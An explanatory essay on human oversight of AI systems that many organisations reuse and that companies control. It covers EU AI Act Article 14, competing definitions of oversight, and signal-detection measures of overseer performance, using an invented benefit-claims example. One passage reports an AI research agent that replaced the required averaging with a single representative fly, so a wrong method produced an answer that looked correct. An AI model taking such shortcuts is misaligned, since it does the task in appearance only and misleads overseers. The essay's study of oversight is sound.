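# Human oversight of AI systems that are widely reused, depended on and controlled by companies

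## The overseer, the system and the companies behind it

Human oversight of AI means that people deliberately monitor an AI system in use and intervene when it creates risk. A doctor does this when she checks the dose that an insulin-pump program proposes before the patient takes it. So does a benefits manager who notices that an assessment tool has started refusing claims it used to accept, and stops using it until someone finds out why. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in stages, requires systems that the Act classes as "high-risk" to be designed so that people can oversee them.

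Much of the AI now in use is made and run by more than one organisation, so it does not fit the familiar picture of one person who can see what a machine is doing and switch it off. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe products that developers assemble from components that other companies still run and control. The person who notices a fault may then work for one organisation and the people able to repair it for another, under a contract that neither of them wrote.

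### The system and the people around it

Article 3 of the Act, in the European Commission's text, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input what to produce, such as a forecast, text, a suggestion or a decision. A system includes a model, which is the trained component that turns an input into an output, and whatever makes the model usable for a task, such as screens, database connections, written instructions and fixed rules. A deployed system is one that people use on real cases, not only in tests.

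Several parties develop, supply or use the system. The provider develops the system or the model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A firm that builds another firm's model into a product is also a provider, which the Act calls a "downstream provider". A distributor makes the system available further along the supply chain, and an importer places on the EU market a system that bears the name of a company from outside the EU. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital, a bank or a local authority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, introduced definitions of small and mid-sized companies and narrowed the definition of a "safety component". Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated text, which still defines provider,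 deployer and general-purpose model.

The overseer is a person whom an organisation assigns to monitor the system and intervene in it. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act does not define this role, although Article 14 depends on someone filling it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, uses "human operator" for someone who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In the Act, however, "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and the other parties that supply or use the system. Writers also disagree about how much an overseer must be able to do for the work to count as oversight.

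The last group is the people affected by the outputs, such as patients, job applicants and claimants. Article 3 does not define them either. They may not know, as the EDPS points out, that a system was used in the decision, so they may have no reason to suspect that a strange result came from a faulty tool.

An AI system's supply chain consists of the organisations that produce, host, adapt, sell and use it. Data flows connect these organisations. The customer's software sends a request over a network to the provider's computers, which run the model and return the answer. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of exam-proctoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition for sale to universities. A student flagged by that software deals with the university, which deals with the software firm, which deals with Amazon. Each party may know little about anyone more than a step or two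 away in the chain.

### An invented example: the benefit claims

The following case and its figures are invented. Company A hosts a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into many different products. Company B builds it into a tool that assesses claims for welfare benefits. The tool reads the application and supporting documents, then proposes whether to pay and how much. Two hundred local authorities each use it for 1,000 claims a day and assign caseworkers to oversee it. The tool gets 1% of claims wrong, meaning that a correct application of the benefit rules would not have produced its assessment.

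Each authority therefore receives about 10 wrong assessments out of 1,000 a day. Across all the authorities, the tool handles 200,000 claims a day and gets 2,000 wrong. Some errors deny people money they are entitled to, and others result in overpayments. The 1% error rate is an average, and the errors may be random or may repeatedly affect the same type of claimant.

In rough outline, the parties can see and change the following.

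| Party | Role | Sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Provider of the model | Requests to its model from all its customers, but not what became of a claim | The model, its terms of use, and who has access |
| Company B | Downstream provider of the tool | The tool's workings across authorities, as far as contracts allow | The tool's instructions, rules and screens, and the choice of model |
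| Local authority | Deployer | Its own claims, complaints and appeals | Whether and how its staff use the tool |
| Caseworker | Overseer | The claims that reach her desk | The decision on a claim |
| Claimant | Affected person | Her own decision letter | Nothing directly, though she can contest the decision |

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Older writing on oversight sorts human involvement by where a person stands in relation to a "loop", an image from engineering research on supervisory control. According to *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), the engineer Thomas Sheridan used "supervisory control" for work in which people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop. A thermostat runs a simple control loop in which it reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again.

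A human in the loop takes part in every decision. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) uses the term for robotic weapons that select targets and use force only on a human command. In the benefit-claims example, a caseworker would confirm or correct each assessment before a letter went out. Sources disagree about whether people can do this at volume. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls intervention in every decision cycle "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, accepts that the volume of actions often makes it impossible, but its non-binding guide still gives it as the usual recommendation for high-risk uses, even high-volume ones. In one of the guide's examples, a public official validates each amount that a system proposes for family aid. If a proper check took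 five minutes, an authority with 1,000 claims a day would need about 83 hours of work daily, or some eleven full-time caseworkers.

A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, but sources differ on when that person intervenes. Human Rights Watch describes a supervisor who can override a weapon's actions. The European Commission describes intervention while the system is being designed and monitoring while it operates. AESIA describes intervention after the system has acted, with the power to reverse the action, and does not particularly recommend this arrangement for high-risk uses because some harms are hard to undo. If a caseworker reverses a refusal three weeks after it goes out instead of stopping it beforehand, for example, the family has already gone three weeks without money.

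A human on the loop can also have almost no control over the system. Human Rights Watch cites the military analyst Peter Singer, who says the operator of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, has half a second to overrule it. The organisation therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous when human supervision is too limited to make a practical difference.

Human in command is the broadest of the three labels. Catelijne Muller, rapporteur for the EESC's 2017 opinion *Artificial Intelligence*, said when presenting it that people should decide whether, when and how they use AI, and which tasks they hand over to it. The EESC is the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil-society groups. Two years later the European Commission defined the approach as the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its economic, social and legal effects,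 and to decide when, if ever, to use it. An authority exercises this kind of command when it declines to buy the benefit tool or keeps it away from disability claims, even if no one there reviews any individual assessments.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the loop metaphor itself. In a control loop, readings come in from sensors and instructions go back to the machinery, so the path ends where it began. They argue that decision systems have no such return path, since the data come from many places and the outcome does not routinely travel back to those places. They add that the phrase "in the loop" blurs two meanings. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means passing on information, normally without expecting action, whereas a control loop exists to produce action. This ambiguity lets a supplier advertise a human presence without showing that the human has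 any effect.

The objection fits the benefit tool rather well. When a thermostat fails, its sensor registers that the room is cold, but nothing in the tool's normal operation registers a wrongly refused claim. The authority finds out only if a caseworker catches the mistake or the claimant complains. Wilson and colleagues' argument is conceptual, though. They do not measure whether the phrase leads anyone to build worse safeguards, and regulators still use it.

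Another gap is that all of the labels place a person in relation to one system, which matters more when many organisations share that system. A caseworker can be "in the loop" on every claim, and her authority can be "in command" of its own use of the tool, while nobody in any of the two hundred authorities has a say over the underlying model.

### Infrastructural, reused, company-controlled

Three conditions produce that situation. They often occur together and are easy to run into one another, but they are separate properties.

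A system is infrastructural when many other activities depend on it and it is hard to replace at short notice. The idea draws on Star and Ruhleder's *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), which treats infrastructure as a relation between a technology and somebody's organised work, not as a kind of thing, such as a pipe or a railway track. The paper therefore asks *when* something is infrastructure instead of *what* is. For example, a cook uses the water system to make dinner, while a plumber works on the system itself. An overseer is more like the plumber, because she has to keep examining something that everyone around her has good reason to take for granted.

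Star and Ruhleder listed eight features of infrastructure, and most of them apply directly to the benefit tool. Infrastructure sits inside other arrangements, as the tool would if the payment system took its figures without retyping. It supports each task without having to be set up again, and it reaches beyond one site or event. Newcomers learn it as part of joining the workplace. It shapes working habits and is shaped by them, and it connects to other tools through standards. It builds on what was there before and inherits the old limitations, and people notice it when it breaks.

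Their evidence came from a system that did not make it. The Worm Community System was custom software for about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny nematode, and its designers meant it to become the field's main channel for information. Over three years the ethnographers interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists in 25 laboratories. Most respondents said they liked the system, yet most had not signed on, and many turned to the early World Wide Web instead. So a company cannot make its product infrastructural by announcing it, and equally a modest tool can become so without anyone having decided that it should. The weakness of the account, for a regulator, is that it supplies no threshold. A rough practical test is to ask what would stop on Monday morning if the system went off on Sunday night. (The Act's term "critical infrastructure" is something else, a legal category that it takes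 over from a 2022 directive.)

Reuse refers to how many purposes and users one model serves. The European Commission's text includes this in its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which others can integrate into a variety of downstream systems. In the benefit-claims example, reuse occurs at two levels: two hundred authorities share Company B's tool, and Company A's model may also be part of a tutoring app and a bank's complaints desk. A fault in the tool affects only the authorities, while a fault in the model can appear in all three places and look different in each.

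Company control means that the owner decides who may use a system and what changes are made to it. The extent of that control depends mostly on how the company releases the model. A hosted model runs on the company's computers and customers reach it over a network, so the company can alter it or cut off access. Cobbe and colleagues observe that such models stay under the provider's control even while customers use them in all kinds of applications, and that a provider may change its terms or withdraw a service. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, and its maker cannot take it back. EU legislators also take this difference into account. The recitals of the 2026 amendment refer to providers "retaining effective control" through a platform or web interface, and allow a system's release strategy, including open-source release, to be considered when judging which corrective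 measures are reasonable.

Any of these conditions can hold without the others. A ministry may depend heavily on a payments program it wrote for itself decades ago, though no company controls the program and nobody else runs it. Thousands of hobbyists may reuse an open-weight model that no essential service depends on. A start-up company controls the scheduling assistant it is testing in a single clinic, but the staff could stop using it tomorrow.

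The benefit tool meets all three conditions once the authorities have reorganised their work around it, and changing one condition leaves the others in place. Suppose Company B had built the tool on an open-weight model and ran that model on its own machines. The authorities would depend on the tool as heavily as before, and one model would still be used for 200,000 assessments a day, but Company B rather than Company A would be able to change or withdraw it.

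## How writers define human oversight

Suppose the benefit tool begins to misread a new style of rent statement and refuses claims it should have approved. A caseworker notices one of these refusals and overrides it, so the family gets its money. Some weeks later Company A retrains its model, adjusting it with further examples until it reads the new statements correctly. By then one local authority has ended its contract with Company B because of the wrong refusals.

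Each of these acts spares claimants some harm, and in each case people decided to act. Whether they all count as human oversight depends on the definition. Almost any definition covers the override, though not always under the name "human oversight". The definitions differ over the retraining and, most of all, over the end of the contract.

### The wording of Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets an aim for human oversight, describes two kinds of measure and lists some abilities, but does not explicitly define the term, so readers have to infer its meaning. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, dated 27 July 2026, marks no changes to the article from that month's amendment of the Act.

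Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that natural persons (human beings, not companies) can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for such systems.

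Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some of them into the system before it goes on the market, where technically feasible. Company B might add a screen that shows the line of the rent statement behind each refusal, or block every refusal letter until a caseworker confirms it. The deployer carries out others, such as having a second caseworker read each refusal. A system may rely on either kind or both. The provider must also identify the deployer's measures in advance, so caseworkers may be following an oversight plan that a software company largely wrote.

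Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected performance (a caseworker would need to know, for instance, that the tool reads faint scans badly);
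- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 87% describes the claimant's eligibility or the quality of the scan;
- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

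Paragraph 5 of Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Article 14 sets a number of checkers only for this use. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

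Paragraph 4 covers only what people can do. It does not require a caseworker to override anything, and it does not address her workload. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticised the 2021 draft of the Act along these lines. The draft divided duties between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it, which in their view left nobody really responsible for the combination of person and machine. It also did not require the organisation to train its overseer or give her any authority. The final Act fixes much of this, although it still divides the duties. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

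The Act's concept of oversight is also narrow in time. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a 2025 seminar at which the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed many ways people keep AI in check, including approving outputs, monitoring samples of them, and re-examining contested decisions. She pointed out that Articles 14 and 26 cover only some of these, because the Act requires oversight to take place during use and the overseer to be able to intervene. The EDPS, by contrast, would also include human judgement at the design stage and in audits after the decision. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) finds that the Act also lacks provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole and on how long oversight must last.

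The caseworker's override is plainly oversight under paragraph 4(d). Company A's retraining is not, because Article 14 gives companies the job of making oversight possible, though other parts of the Act may require someone to repair the fault. Ending the contract is harder to classify. A caseworker who sets the tool aside for one claim has decided not to use it "in any particular situation". A head of service who abandons it for every future claim has made a broader decision, and may not be someone the authority assigned to oversight. The stop button in paragraph 4(e) is a closer match, but a halt need not be permanent. One of the seminar's working groups, which looked at hiring software, also asked what a "safe state" would be for systems that do not run in real time. Turning off the benefit tool would leave 1,000 claims a day piling up at each authority, which would not be safe for the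 claimants. The Act's rules on withdrawing and recalling systems are in other articles.

### Oversight in three layers

A much wider definition came from the same seminar. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it.

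"Deliberate" means that an organisation has given someone the job and trained them for it. A caseworker from another office who happens to notice a wrong refusal and corrects it is therefore not overseeing the tool. The definition also allows oversight to be "distributed" across several people, levels of management or organisations. By this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding form is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. It is harder to recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. It is hardest to do this while leaving the good outputs alone, so that the person and the system together outperform either by itself.

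Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people watch the system as it runs and halt, change or override single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people look across many cases, often over days or weeks, and then retrain or redesign the system, or change the task, staffing or organisation around it. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual obligations. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist that the system be retrained.

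Their hiring example shows what each layer of oversight adds. A program transcribes applicants' recorded video interviews and scores each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor sound produces bad transcripts, particularly for people whose first language is not English, and bad transcripts can lower scores. A hiring manager can ignore a score when the recording is poor, but because she sees one applicant at a time, she cannot easily tell that the program marks down a whole group. A technician can detect this by comparing scores between groups, and may stop the scoring module. Compliance officers then judge whether the pattern amounts to unfair treatment, and they can also stop the module.

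The team used a template to record who monitors what and who may intervene in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. But the team filled in the template themselves, so these cases show that people can apply the scheme, not that it reduces harm.

Under this definition, the override is real-time oversight and the retraining can be systemic oversight. The seminar report's summary places oversight "typically at runtime", and one working group held that training, design and organisational conditions only enable oversight. These positions are compatible with the definition if work is classified by what prompted it. Company B enables oversight when it designs a clear screen before launch, while engineers intervene when they retrain a model because someone monitoring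 it found a pattern of wrong refusals. Gaube and colleagues draw their oversight process as a feedback loop, which is open to Wilson and colleagues' objection to that metaphor, because in the benefit case Company A learns of a wrong refusal only if people at the authority and at Company B pass the news on.

Whether ending the contract counts as human oversight depends on who ends it and why. The framework allows for large interventions. In its radiology example, a governance committee limits the AI tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. If an official whose job includes monitoring the benefit tool ends the contract because the refusals are harming people, that looks like the same kind of intervention, only permanent. It is not oversight if the finance department ends the contract because a rival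 is cheaper, even though claimants are no longer subject to the faulty tool.

The word "sufficiently" is a weak point in the definition. The seminar's legal working group accepted that any threshold for sufficient oversight needs a normative judgement, and a company and a claimant may set that threshold differently.

### Control before, oversight after

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight and use "supervision" for both. They would object that the definitions above combine the two. Control is operational, and people build it in beforehand or exercise it while the system runs to prevent failures. Oversight is either part of management and governance or happens after the fact. It mostly detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid them in future.

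Some writers take their definitions partly from work on company boards, in which one scholar defined control as the capacity to start, limit or end an action and another defined oversight as watching other people's activities without acting directly. Under these definitions, a human in the loop and an emergency shutdown are forms of control over AI. Oversight includes red-teaming (attacking a system before release to find its weaknesses), management reviews, accident reports, appeals and liability for damage. The person who can overrule or stop the machine, who is central to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, therefore mostly exercises control rather than oversight.

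An appeal can return money to a family, but it cannot undo an eviction caused by a wrong refusal, so appeals come too late to be a safeguard against eviction. Alerting a manager to a surge in refusals also prevents nothing unless somebody can then halt the tool, which is why Manheim and Homewood hold that preventive oversight always needs control. They want developers and deployers to record, for each safeguard, which risk it addresses, when it operates, what the human does, how it can fail and when someone will review it. Where no better measure exists, they suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If caseworkers review half of all claims, notice 60% of the wrong assessments among them and correct 90% of those they notice, they correct 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27% of the errors, or about three of the ten that reach each authority daily.

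The distinction between oversight and control is less clear than the definitions suggest, however. Manheim and Homewood's category of "active oversight" includes people who monitor a system in real time and step in, which sounds much like control. They concede that some arrangements blur the boundary, and they discuss a factory line on which a person inspects the finished goods. If the "system" is the machinery, the inspector oversees it from outside and removes its failures afterwards. If the system is the whole factory, the inspector is a human in the loop and part of its control. Manheim and Homewood regard the choice between these views as a management decision that affects how people run the line.

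The caseworker is in the inspector's position. If she overrides the refusal before the letter goes out, she is controlling the claims process or overseeing the tool, depending on where one draws the boundary. Reversing the refusal three weeks later is oversight. Retraining the model is control over how it will behave from then on, although an oversight decision may have led to it. Deciding to end the contract is governance and therefore oversight, while switching the tool off is control.

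### Definitions that start from purpose

While the approaches so far describe what overseers do, Crootof and colleagues ask what purpose the human serves. They begin with a deliberately narrow definition of a human in the loop, as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. The definition doesn't require the person to be useful, so it includes someone who approves every output unread. Crootof and colleagues wanted to study the law as it is, and lawmakers often put people in exactly that position.

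Other writers define oversight more strictly. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which concerns AI agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, lists four components of effective oversight: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Users without the authority or resources for this risk becoming "liability sponges", people who take the blame. Both definitions are defensible, but the stricter one leaves researchers without a word for ineffective oversight, and the broader one may lead regulators to accept ineffective oversight as a safeguard.

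Crootof and colleagues call their own narrow definition misleading, because people shape an automated system at every point. In their example, a lift has had no human in the loop since lift operators left if its task is to travel to the requested floor, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, looking only at the caseworker leaves out the engineers who set the tool's thresholds and the managers who bought it, whom a regulator could also address.

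They then distinguish nine roles. In the familiar corrective role, a person corrects plain errors, bias, and decisions that don't fit unusual circumstances. Their example is Michigan, where the unemployment agency let a program called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, the figure was still 44%. In a resilience role, a person keeps things going when the system breaks down, or stops it in an emergency.

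Several roles of human overseers have little to do with accuracy. A caseworker may be there to give reasons for a refusal (justificatory), to spare claimants the indignity of being judged by a machine alone (dignitary), or to be answerable for the result (accountability). Her presence may only show that somebody has done something about automation (stand-in). She may also slow the process down usefully (friction), preserve a job that automation would have removed ("warm body"), or help claimants use the software (interface).

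One person can hold several of these roles, and the roles can conflict. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids and other controlled drugs. The company behind one such algorithm insists that its score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so her accountability discourages her from correcting it.

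Risk-based definitions of human oversight have trouble accounting for some of its purposes. Corrêa and colleagues note that earlier EU policy documents tied oversight to human autonomy, an aim that the AI Act does not state. They add empathy as a reason for oversight, giving the example of a teacher who extends a deadline after learning that a failing pupil is caring for siblings. Similarly, an authority might employ a caseworker so that claimants can explain themselves to a person. If she never changes a decision, she reduces no harm that appears in the error figures, but she may still have done what the authority wanted. Dignity is a fundamental right in the EU, so Article 14 arguably already protects it, and the definition would then cover her work. But there would be no obvious way to tell whether she is succeeding.

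Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), is more sceptical of human oversight. He reads the empirical studies as consistently showing that it does not improve performance, and he asks why lawmakers keep it. His answer is that it serves organisations as a management tool for coordinating legal compliance, efficiency and the distribution of accountability and liability.

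He distinguishes three legal forms, in which the overseer is a final decision-maker, a system operator or a supply chain input. In the benefit example, the caseworker who signs each decision would be a final decision-maker, and an employee who monitors the tool's performance and can halt it would be a system operator. Reviewers whom Company B hires and supplies with the software as a component might be an input. Each has a different relationship to the organisation that controls the automation, and a different party could have to answer for an error in the same claim.

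The EDPS warns organisations against using a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Goldenfein sees distributing accountability as part of how oversight requirements work in practice. Definitions that mention only safety leave this out, but oversight that distributes accountability may also protect people. For example, an authority may want a caseworker's signature to protect itself legally, and the caseworker may still notice that the system misread a rent statement.

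### Is the disagreement only about words?

Goldenfein's account sorts working arrangements, so it gives no verdict on single acts. The others can be set side by side.

| Definition | Caseworker overrides a refusal | Company A retrains the model | Authority ends the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Gaube and colleagues | Yes, real-time oversight | Yes, systemic oversight, if it responds to monitoring | Yes, if an assigned overseer does it to reduce risk |
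| Manheim and Homewood | Control or oversight, depending on timing and the system's boundary | Control, perhaps following an oversight decision | Oversight, which people carry out through control |
| Crootof and colleagues, narrow definition | Yes | No | No |
| Crootof and colleagues, wider view | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A simple way to test whether a dispute is only verbal is to drop the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Very little remains about the override, because every writer in the table can accept that a caseworker should be able to correct a wrong refusal. Calling this control or oversight affects how it is documented more than how the claimant is treated.

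The definition of oversight can affect what a company owes under a contract. A scholar's definition is not binding by itself, and under the AI Act the duty to repair a fault does not depend on calling the repair "oversight". But suppose the authority's contract requires Company B to "support effective human oversight" without defining the phrase. If it has the meaning of Article 14, Company B owes the authority a comprehensible screen, instructions and a means of overriding and stopping the tool. If it has the meaning that Gaube and colleagues give it, the authority could also demand error figures from many cases and a named person with the power to act on them, which would be a different service at a different price. Standards could settle the meaning for many contracts at once. Manheim and Homewood observe that EU policy has left standards bodies to define meaningful oversight, and according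 to Corrêa and colleagues, the International Organization for Standardization was drafting guidelines on human oversight for all types of organisation in 2025.

The definition also affects who is blamed for a mistake. If overseeing the tool means checking its outputs, a wrong refusal that the caseworker misses is the caseworker's fault. If oversight includes watching for patterns and acting on them, the same refusal may be the fault of a manager who ignored forty complaints about rent statements, or of a company that did not act on the figures it had.

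The most important difference between the definitions is whether oversight includes ending the contract. Under the narrow definitions, an authority can truthfully report that trained people oversee every claim even if nobody is responsible for asking whether to keep the tool. A wider definition gives somebody that responsibility, and that person needs evidence from more than one employee's work and the power to act against the wishes of colleagues who depend on the tool.

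Even the wider definitions work poorly for decisions that the company makes itself. Suppose Company B discontinues the tool because it loses money. Two hundred authorities would lose it at once, whether it was harming or helping their claimants. Under Gaube and colleagues' definition, this is not oversight, because no one acted to reduce a risk. It could have been oversight if Company B had discontinued the tool because of the wrong refusals. The authorities would have the same backlog in either case, and settling the definition would not give them any say in the decision.

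## What an overseer can detect and correct

A caseworker can override a wrong refusal in a second, but first she has to open the claim, work out what the benefit rules would give, notice that her result differs from the refusal the tool proposed, and decide that the tool is more likely to be mistaken than she is. She then has to change the decision before the letter goes out. Her power to override doesn't help the family if a long queue leads her to skip the rent statement, or if she finds the mistake an hour after the letter has left.

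### What the job requires

Data & Society lists four components of effective oversight, which cover these steps: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. The caseworker needs to know that the tool misreads faint scans, see the scan as well as the verdict, be able to change the result, and do so in time. Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh, who wrote the list, argue that intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell what the system has done. But a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an AI agent did, and in the agents Passi and Singh observed, builders had mostly worked on intervention and neglected knowledge and observation.

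Their evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests such agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and appeared correct. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

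Checking the steps is slow. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. These cases come from a few settings and don't show how often such failures occur. But they suggest that checking outputs may not be enough, because a benefit tool can correctly refuse one claim for a reason that will be wrong for the next.

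Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can really change the system or its effects. A broken stop button, or an override that the office routinely ignores, is only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
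- Self-control: she can choose a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or plain boredom may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the other interests involved.

Data & Society's list leaves out the overseer's intentions, which matter a great deal in an office. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to guard against unfair hiring and also invite only the best candidates to interview. A caseworker whose own manager counts closed claims has a similar conflict. Making her answerable for her decisions may lead her to read more carefully, or to avoid overrides if each one means writing a report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore makes it a design principle that overriding should not harm an overseer's career where managers measure throughput. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight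 of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about the overseer's job, adds that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work satisfying.

The conditions do not specify how much power or knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and they left this vague on purpose because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. But an authority needs numbers to decide how many caseworkers to employ, and a caseworker who meets all four conditions to a reasonable degree can still overlook a misread figure.

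### Spotting errors as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose measuring this part of the work with signal detection theory, which describes how well people pick out a signal from noise. In the benefit office the signal is a wrong assessment. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong assessments that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct assessments that she also flags. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

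d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. If she flags right and wrong assessments equally often, d′ is zero, and it rises as she gets better at telling them apart.

Both rates are necessary because a caseworker who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that tests of people who check AI work reward suspicion if they score only the hits.

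Suppose one authority's tool assesses 1,000 claims in a day and gets 10 wrong. If its caseworkers have an H of 0.6 and an F of 0.05, which are invented rates, they flag 6 of the 10 errors and miss 4. They also flag 5% of the 990 correct assessments, or about 50 claims. Only 6 of their roughly 56 flags (11%) are right, even though a d′ of 1.9 is far better than guessing. Now suppose Company B improves the tool until it gets only one claim a day wrong, while the caseworkers' H and F stay the same.

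| One authority's day | 10 errors in 1,000 | 1 error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 6 | 0.6 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 0.4 |
| Correct assessments flagged | about 50 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | about 1% |
| Reading time per error caught | 5.6 hours | 56 hours |

The last row assumes two minutes a claim, which comes to 2,000 minutes, or just over 33 hours, a day. The authority therefore needs more than four full-time reviewers before anyone looks into a flag.

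Claimants are better off with the improved tool, which leaves 0.4 errors a day uncaught instead of 4. The overseer's position is what gets worse. About 99 of every 100 flags she raises turn out to be groundless, so she will probably raise fewer, and on the theory's own terms she should. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the ideal threshold for flagging:

β* = [Pr(right) ÷ Pr(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M)]

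V_CR and V_H measure how good it is to leave a right output alone and to catch a wrong one, while C_FA and C_M measure how bad a false alarm and a miss are. The overseer should flag a claim when what she sees is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong assessment as from a right one. Suppose the second bracket is 1/50, because the authority treats a missed error as fifty times as serious as a needless check. Then β* is about 2 for the old tool (990 ÷ 10 ÷ 50) and about 20 for the new one (999 ÷ 1 ÷ 50). Under the usual assumption of two equally wide bell curves, an ideal overseer with a d′ of 1.9 would catch about 72% of the old tool's errors but only about 26% of the new tool's. She can still tell right assessments from wrong ones as well as before, but she needs stronger evidence to justify stopping a letter.

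*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which concerns people classifying images of blood cells, describes the "prevalence effect", in which people answer "no" more often and miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Sterz and colleagues describe a slower process, "learned carelessness", in which a person turns her attention to other work because nothing has gone wrong for a while. Passi and Singh conclude that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

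An authority might save reviewers' time by sending them only some of the claims. A system's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many the authority would need to send. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

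Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say that an overseer correctly flagged an unfair output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) shows how this choice can go wrong in hiring. A provider may define fairness by a statistical measure, but an overseer who is there to protect applicants' rights should apply EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics and more on context and judges' intuition. Two competent overseers could therefore disagree about whether a flag was a hit or a false alarm.

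### Relying on the machine too much, or too little

The figures above are based on a fixed sensitivity for the caseworker. In practice, she usually sees the tool's answer before forming her own, and it affects what she notices. Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. Commission is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission is failing to act because the machine did not prompt the person to.

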